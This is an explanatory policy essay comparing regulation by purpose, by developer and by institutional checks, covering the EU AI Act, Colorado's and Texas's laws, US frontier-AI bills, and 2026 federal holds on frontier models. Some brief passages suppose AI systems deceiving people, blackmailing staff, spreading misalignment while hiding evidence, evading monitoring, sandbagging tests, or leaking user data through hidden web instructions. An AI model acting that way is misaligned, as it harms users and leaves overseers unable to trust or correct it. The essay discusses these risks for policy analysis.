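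Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful file or website. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email doesn't have access to. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, for example in software that scans attachments.

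Their argument is strongest for outputs that are harmless until someone misuses them, and weaker for outputs that do harm in almost any setting, such as sexual images of children. It can also lead to rules that don't target purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model, but they conclude that the law should target the companies that run those systems and processes.

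Civil-rights advocates often want more regulation than either group. They worry about employers, landlords, banks and hospitals that use software to make decisions about people, and want those organisations to look for discrimination before anyone complains. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The researchers found this by comparing the records of nearly 50,000 people, which no individual patient could have done. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an American advocacy group, backed a 2024 Senate bill that would have required independent checks of such software before and after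 organisations started using it.

### Liability after the fact

Investors mostly have in mind the ordinary law of crimes, contracts and injuries. A small Canadian case shows how that law works. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares.

1. Someone suffers a loss and learns what caused it. The chatbot told Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline then refused to pay, because its actual policy did not allow this. Moffatt had kept a screenshot.
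2. The victim finds a general law that covers the conduct. Moffatt relied on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it.
3. A court decides who is responsible. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.
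4. The loser pays, and others take notice. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, but every company with a chatbot now had a reason to check its answers.

Nobody had to define AI or fill in a form beforehand. The weakness is that people must first find out how the software affected them. Moffatt could see what the chatbot had told him, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, let alone how it ranked everyone else's.

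### Annex III of the EU AI Act

Rules on how AI is used can require organisations to check their software for problems and tell people about the software before it causes harm. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, would fall under employment.

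1. The company compares the program's intended purpose with the list. Its instructions and advertising count as evidence of that purpose, and ranking applicants is on the list.
2. It checks for an exemption. A program that performs only a narrow procedural task may qualify, but one that profiles people cannot.
3. Before selling the program, the company has to assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and make sure that the program keeps logs and that a person can oversee it. For most uses on the list, the company judges its own compliance. It then registers the program in an EU database.
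4. An employer who buys the program must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of overseeing it, and tell applicants about it. Public bodies, and companies that assess people for credit or for life and health insurance, must also consider the effects on fundamental rights before they start.
5. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the employer to explain the part the program played.

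Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties apply whether the program uses a language model or another kind of AI. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may take on the duties of a high-risk system's maker, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The European Commission can add uses within the eight areas without a new statute.

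Employers did not yet have to do any of this in December 2026, because EU legislators had agreed in May to postpone the duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that agreement among the signs of growing concern about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider its own law.

### What became of Colorado's law

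Colorado passed its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024, and supporters presented it as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the Act would mainly have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that built or used "high-risk" systems and required annual impact assessments, which are written studies of the harm a system might do.

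The Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The legislature then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Two months after the repeal, a federal proposal still singled out the old Act for banning "algorithmic discrimination", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

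The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Software does this when its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for example by ranking people. The bill mainly requires companies to tell people about the software, instead of requiring them to look for discrimination in advance.

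Suppose a landlord uses a screening program that recommends rejecting a tenant. The landlord must give notice of the program beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, the landlord must describe the decision and the program's role in plain language. The tenant can then correct factual errors and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to reverse the decision, and look at the underlying evidence without simply accepting the program's answer. The landlord has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The company that made the program must tell the landlord what it is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it is unreliable.

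State discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide the fault between the landlord and the software company. The company is liable only if the landlord used the program in a way that the company intended, advertised or agreed to. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a business 60 days to fix a problem first. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

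As of late November 2026, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked the state to strengthen the rules.

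The new statute uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the new term is also hard to define. It covers any technology that computes something from personal data to help make a decision about an individual, so legislators had to exclude calculators, spell-checkers and some spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is exempt only if a person has to analyse it and it uses no machine learning, so this law about purposes still depends partly on the technique used.

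Laws with similar purposes can also differ greatly in scope. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement and the business is above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Colorado's law has no minimum business size. A landlord with four flats who gives real weight to a program's recommendation but makes the final choice would have duties in Colorado and none in California.

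### Are purpose rules lighter?

Perault's view that purpose rules are the lighter option is true of liability after the fact, which burdens a careful business little until someone suffers harm. It is often untrue of advance duties. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many purpose rules add procedures throughout the economy, on top of the laws companies already have to obey.

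The total cost of a regulation depends on how many businesses it covers as well as how much each one spends to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies that develop the most advanced AI, whereas a rule on hiring and lending could cover tens of thousands of employers and banks. If 50,000 businesses each spent $10,000 a year on compliance, the total would be $500 million a year, the same as if ten developers each spent $50 million.

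Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required a yearly impact assessment for any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, including employment decisions. When a small business advertises a job on social media, an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, the business might have needed an impact assessment and a risk management plan just to post the advertisement, or even to get a chatbot's help with the job description.

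The bill's text weakens this example. HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, exempted small businesses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves mention. It defined a substantial factor as one that was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more than any other. Help with a job description would seldom meet that definition. The bill also defined "consumer" to exclude people acting in an employment context, so it is unclear how far, if at all, it would have protected job applicants.

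The example is still plausible for a large employer, and the concern behind it is real. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. Facebook showed the lumber job ads to an audience that was about 90% male and the supermarket cashier ads to an audience that was about 85% female. But the bill placed the duty on the wrong company, because an employer cannot inspect or change Facebook's algorithm, and so its impact assessment would have done little about this.

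The bill would also have required a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification. Fortune (2025) quotes Ball's warning that developers modify the most advanced language models almost monthly, so businesses would be rewriting these documents constantly. The bill counted only deliberate changes that increased the risk of discrimination, which would have excluded many updates. But a business would still have had to find out which updates counted, and the developer might not know either.

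Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that companies' senior managers would probably take control of decisions about AI to limit legal risk, leaving employees less room to experiment. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefit of a general technology comes largely from many people finding uses for it.

Texas eventually passed a much narrower law, which Littler says is due to take effect on 1 January 2026. According to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), private employers need not tell applicants that they use AI. The law prohibits discrimination by AI only if someone intends it, and an unequal effect alone cannot prove intent. This rule is light, but it would not have covered the hospital software, because nobody had set out to disadvantage Black patients.

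Colorado's 2026 law exempts advertising and tools that only help someone draft a document, so neither the social media post nor the job description would create new duties. Legislators can therefore make a purpose rule less burdensome by wording it carefully, though Colorado's did so partly by leaving skewed advertisements to other laws.

### Deception that nobody chose

Rules about purpose are less effective against harm that no person intends. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model could learn during training to deceive people, and that its users usually couldn't detect this. If a company's AI accounting assistant started blackmailing staff, the company would still have been using it for accounting, and its own employees would be the victims.

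One reply is that liability does not require a bad purpose. Air Canada never meant to mislead Moffatt, but it had to pay because it had not taken reasonable care. Duties that apply before any harm occurs need not depend on purpose either. If an electricity company must test its control software and keep a person in charge, that duty applies whether the danger comes from a programming error or from a deceptive model.

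This reply is convincing when the user could have prevented the harm by testing the system or limiting its access. It is much less convincing if a model behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, because a court may then find that no user was careless. The EU AI Act's advance duties also do little about accidents during training, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market.

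Legislators could close that gap by adding the development of advanced AI to the list of high-risk uses. But only a handful of companies develop advanced AI, so the entry would differ little from a rule aimed at those companies. The roadmap from a16z also includes federal tests that would cover a model's ability to evade human control, a tacit admission that punishing misuse is not enough.

### Purposes that people misstate

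A police chief can lie about the reason for a search, and businesses can describe their software in whatever way gives them the fewest legal duties. Colorado's law does not cover a chatbot if nobody advertises, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. So a developer can avoid most duties by adding a sentence to its terms, even if it suspects some customers will ignore the ban. A landlord who uses the chatbot to reject tenants is probably still covered, but can claim the chatbot only summarised the applications, which the law allows.

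New York City's experience suggests that rules based on how software is used can be hard to enforce. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish a bias audit if software substantially assists or replaces their discretion in hiring. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Because employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that threshold, outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke the law.

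Defenders of purpose rules can answer that courts have always had to work out what people were doing. Fraud trials seldom include a confession, so juries rely on emails, payments and the defendant's behaviour. A statute can make this easier by basing its test on effects instead of intentions. Colorado's test is whether the software affected the decision, and businesses must keep records for three years. The state's draft rules add a presumption about when software has had a material influence, though Crenshaw wants that presumption narrowed. A presumption helps a rejected tenant, who does not have the business's logs. But someone still has to request the logs, and staffing equal to two-fifths of one employee limits how many requests can be made.

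### Punishment that comes too late

Ball imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law punished only users, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Ball thinks enforcement after the fact should remain the main response to illegal uses of AI, but finds it unjust for the police and the taxpayer to bear the whole burden.

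A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose a swindler makes $500 from each victim and has a one-in-1,000 chance of being punished for each fraud. A fine would have to exceed $500,000 per fraud to make the crime unprofitable on average, and few swindlers could pay that. A developer that notices the pattern and closes the swindler's account stops all the frauds at once.

A purpose rule can instead place a duty on someone whose help the criminal needs. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's companies usually split the cost, which gives both a reason to delay suspicious payments. The rule applies whether or not the scammer used AI.

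The same approach can help with some of the most serious dangers. Someone who designs a virus with AI may still have to order DNA from a supplier, and many suppliers already check their orders for dangerous sequences. A law requiring these checks would cover orders from every attacker, including those who had never used AI. But the law would have to be in force before the order arrived, and not every attack depends on a supplier. Someone who uses a capable model to break into a hospital's computers may need only the model and an internet connection.

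## The case for regulating companies and their customers

Someone who uses a stolen model to break into a hospital's computers has committed a crime, but the problem began at the company that let the model be stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should start with that company. Under their proposal, a developer above a certain size would be accountable for all its potentially dangerous activities, whether or not a particular model is the cause. Other rules on actors govern which customers may buy the most capable systems. The American government and the AI companies tried several such rules in 2026.

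### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software would probably not be covered, because its software only drives. Because planned spending counts, the statute would cover a well-funded new company that could train a dangerous model before it has a full year of accounts.

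The amount is only an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute alone. Proponents expect any spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. Legislators who know little about machine learning can also understand a budget more easily than a training method.

A spending trigger also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Suppose a developer adjusts its main model every fortnight and keeps connecting it to new software. If the law requires a safety report for each new model, the developer might have to file 26 reports a year or none, depending on the definition. Under the entity-based version, it would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. It would also report between those regular reports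 if it made a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

The proposal also gives developers less reason to avoid testing than rules that apply once a model shows a dangerous property. Those rules give developers a reason not to look for the property, or not to tell anyone about it, whereas the proposal covers a company that has spent $1 billion whatever its tests find.

### Banks, drugs and AI developers

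American law mostly regulates medicines one product at a time, while many of its rules for banks depend on the size and condition of the whole institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk changes over time. A pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

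They think AI developers are more like banks, because a developer usually keeps running its models after selling access to them. A model that passed every test in March may be unsafe in June if someone has found a way to hide instructions in a web page that make it reveal a user's data, or if the company has dismissed the people who watched for such attacks.

The contrast with medicines is slightly oversimplified, because regulators still have to watch the company even where the law starts with a product. American regulators inspect drug factories as well as approving drugs, since a change in manufacturing can contaminate an approved drug. In 2018 companies recalled batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, that contained a probable carcinogen, which investigators traced to such a change.

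Banking also shows how supervision of companies can fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In 2018, after lobbying by Silicon Valley Bank and other banks, Congress had raised the main threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the looser rules had contributed to the collapse, and that its examiners had seen serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. A spending threshold for AI could also be too high, and examiners with full access to a developer could be just as hesitant to act.

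### Risks that a test of the model misses

Testing a model would not reveal some of the dangers that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan. If a foreign government steals a valuable training method from a company, it can build its own powerful model, while the company's model behaves as before. A company may also hire someone who sabotages its monitoring software, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to catch such people. To find such problems, inspectors would have to examine the company's locks, background checks and meeting minutes.

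Other risks come from combining models. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that was not trained on secrets about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that was. Each might pass its own test, but someone with access to both could use the agent to act on information from the weaker model. Similarly, a hundred small models working together may be able to do things that none of them could do alone.

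Companies also use models that they do not sell. A developer might use one to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the developer's other trading software and its staff. It might also use a model to update other models and guard its own network. If that model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something the developer did not intend, it could pass the misalignment on to the models it updates and hide the evidence. A purpose rule for trading would cover the trading model, but only someone who can see the whole company's operations is likely to notice the problem with the misaligned one.

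### What the statutes and bills cover

Legislators have adopted only part of this idea, since they consider a company's size but also require it to have trained a large model. California's SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The RAISE Act's amended definitions, in the New York State Senate's text, use the same two figures.

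Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The three laws are otherwise very similar in scope, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because the leading developers do business in all three states.

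In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act in June that also covered areas such as education and the workforce. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act.

| Text | Models | Company size for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
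| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Frontier models, with a scope much like California's | Revenue above $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
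| FRONTIER Act (House), large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two committees |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Same bill |

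In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then published separate principles that favour federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). None of the federal bills appears to have become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral to committee.

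The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the entity-based proposal because it counts spending. Its threshold is $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, a third of the sample figure from Ball and Ramakrishnan. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than spending. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. A company like that could train the most powerful model in the world and never become a "large" developer under the state laws. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, which require revenue as well as spending.

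The compute test creates a bigger gap. The bill requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that had trained one such model could therefore be covered by the law while most of its products, which took less compute to train, were outside the framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient.

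The bill covers several risks that a model test misses. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model that deceives them to evade monitoring. Their frameworks must address internal use and governance. But developers don't have to report the theft of a training method unless it leads to a reportable incident.

The level of oversight would depend on a company's tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that every frontier developer would publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and large ones would also undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would have to admit a federally licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.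 The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) prefers government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks. The examiners would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capability.

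### The federal holds on new models

While Congress debated, the Trump administration restricted particular models without a new statute. In early June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models are covered. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order says this is not a licensing system.

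Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone.

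Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The legal basis was also uncertain. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a model a question and receives an answer.

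Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI agreed but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

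On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named organisations. Lutnick had decided that the safeguards against diversion were now appropriate, but according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter gave no further detail on the standards and protocols that Anthropic had promised to work on. He later withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 in July. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

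The public therefore knows broadly that the government worried about models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, and about who might obtain it. It doesn't know how capable a model must be before the government steps in. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that this threshold is classified, and the review framework that officials finished in August was still unpublished in September.

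A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the June holds a de facto licensing scheme. ARI's description is more accurate, at least for June, because neither company could sell its best model freely until officials agreed.

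The government has reasons to keep some details secret. Attackers could use a published test of hacking ability to learn which skills to look for, and a developer might train its model to fail the test. But if the threshold is secret, developers cannot plan for it and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competitors alike. The FRONTIER Act would require written findings, deadlines and access to a court. It would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter based on a different reason, such as diversion to a foreign army, might still be lawful.

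### Checking the customer

The June holds ended in lists of approved customers. AI companies had already been choosing customers for some products. The simplest method is to check identity, as banks do before opening an account. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Such checks make it harder for someone to return under another name after the company closes their account. They work less well against organised fraud. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

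A licence adds a judgement about whether the customer should have the product. When the government makes that judgement, as it did for Mythos 5, it can use intelligence that no company has, but it may be slow. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* describes a customer-by-customer process, which is feasible for a few dozen companies but hardly for a product with millions of users.

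Tiered access avoids most of that work. Everyone can use a restricted version, and only those who want fuller access have to prove who they are and why they need it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered to vetted security teams before the government intervened.

### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

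Suppose a security firm wants to know whether a flaw in a hospital's record system would let an attacker in. The most convincing proof is a program that breaks in, which is also what a criminal would ask for. Fable has to handle both requests cautiously because it can't verify who sent them. The firm can instead apply for access to Mythos and show Anthropic that its business is testing networks. Once approved, the firm can ask Mythos for help that Fable might refuse.

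Rules based only on the model cannot distinguish the two products, because both have the same training compute and perplexity, and testing the model without its safeguards would give the same result for both. To judge whether the arrangement was safe, a regulator would need to know how Anthropic vets applicants, how well Fable's safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, and what the company does when an approved customer behaves oddly. These are all facts about the company, which supports the entity-based approach.

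Tiering can reduce the number of criminals who get a model's full hacking ability, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company has a million customers, and one in 10,000 would use that ability to commit crimes. If the company sold the unrestricted version to all of them, 100 criminals would have it. If it approved only 500 organisations with 20 users each, the same rate would mean one criminal among those 10,000 users. Criminals are more likely than other people to apply, but the vetting should turn most of them away.

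That one remaining user might be a disgruntled employee of an approved firm, or a thief with an employee's password. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could strip out Fable's safeguards. Vetting can also exclude people who deserve access, such as a volunteer who maintains software that half the world's websites use but has no employer to vouch for the work.

### Can a company hide its spending?

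It is hard to separate spending on frontier research from a company's other spending. A developer may use the same chips to train a model at night and to answer customers during the day. If it pays $4 billion a year for the chips and attributes 25% of that to development, its development spending is $1 billion. If it attributes 20%, the figure is $800 million, which is below the annual threshold in the sample statute.

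The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" AI development, training or evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. This prevents some accounting tricks, but someone still has to decide what share of a company's spending counts. That decision would mainly affect companies near the spending threshold, because it hardly matters for those that spend tens of billions.

A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none spends enough to be regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat several linked businesses as one employer. They add that such attempts would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

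Rules that target companies still need careful drafting. The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of a developer's affiliates, but defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might leave out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. This is probably a mistake, and Congress could fix it in a few words.

### Developers below the threshold

A company that makes a dangerous model cheaply is harder to regulate. DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, and the model was not catastrophic, but it suggests that a capable developer might one day spend far less than $1 billion. Requiring developers to meet both a compute threshold and a company-size threshold makes the problem worse, because a developer that falls below either one is exempt.

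Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on owning or using capable models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

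They also argue that large developers would still need rules of their own, since new dangers would usually appear there first. This seems right, and it fits with tiered access. If defenders get Mythos before criminals have anything as good, they can find and repair flaws first. The advantage lasts only until a cheaper developer catches up, so it helps little if nobody has made the repairs by then.

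### Who should choose the customers?

Tiered access gives a private company an unusual kind of power. If Anthropic approves one security firm and rejects its competitor, the competitor may lose its clients. An AI company might favour customers who spend more, or turn down a researcher who has criticised it. It might also reject an applicant to avoid being blamed for a mistake.

Letting governments choose who gets access also carries risks. Officials can favour political allies, and foreign governments' access may depend on diplomacy. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June, allied countries that had used them for cyber defence lost them without warning.

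Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company would reduce these risks under either arrangement. Colorado's 2026 law will give rejected tenants some of these protections. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a hearing if the government stops a model, but gives no comparable right to a hospital or security firm that a developer turns away. Such a right would cost little where a few hundred organisations apply, though companies would need to withhold details that might help an impostor.

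### Regulators and the companies they know best

A law that covers five to ten companies costs little to enforce, but its regulator will spend years dealing with the same few people. The regulator's staff will depend on those companies for technical knowledge and may hope to work for them later. Economists call the result regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

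The White House framework has already drawn complaints of this kind. Large developers attended a meeting about it and agreed to it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the rest of the industry did not know which models it covered or which partners would get early access. Small developers that had not seen the terms could hardly object to them.

Large companies often welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, but a rule that begins at $1 billion of spending burdens only the large ones. That threshold doesn't stop large companies from weakening the rules for themselves. ARI says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and concludes that developers should advise on standards but never set them.

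Auditors can be captured too, especially when the company they inspect pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that gave their mortgage securities excellent ratings. The FRONTIER Act bars auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other, though the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. A verification organisation must show that it is independent of the industry. It also has a reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned of the problem.

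ARI would rely on government examiners until enough qualified private ones exist. After that, each developer would have two private verifiers for each type of risk, one that it chooses and one that the government assigns. The assigned verifier would have less reason to please the developer.

Having more than one regulator also protects against capture. California, New York and Illinois can each act if the others become too friendly with the industry. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, although state attorneys general could still help enforce the federal ones. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules, but if the new federal office were captured, no state could compensate with stricter rules of its own. ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum, and its whole scheme would end after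 nine years unless Congress renewed it.

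## The case for institutional checks on governments that use AI

A government has more ways than any company to escape a rule, so people who fear the state most focus less on what an AI system can do than on who must approve its use, who records that use and who can examine the records later. They want abuse to require the cooperation of several people, including some who do not answer to the official giving the order.

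Institutional checks don't require a definition of AI, because a judge can consider a request to use gait recognition as easily as one to use face recognition. They also leave useful tools available. In *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that outright bans on tools such as face recognition would be irresponsible, since unsolved crime is oppressive too. In her view, the danger comes from officials' unchecked power to choose whom to pursue.

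### Five kinds of check

To get a warrant, an officer swears to certain facts before a judge, who normally hears from nobody else. In 2022, face-recognition software wrongly matched Randal Reid with video of a purse thief in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* recounts that the detective did not mention the software and told the judge that "a credible source" had identified Reid. Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail. A rule requiring warrant applications to name any software used would have helped if the detective had obeyed it.

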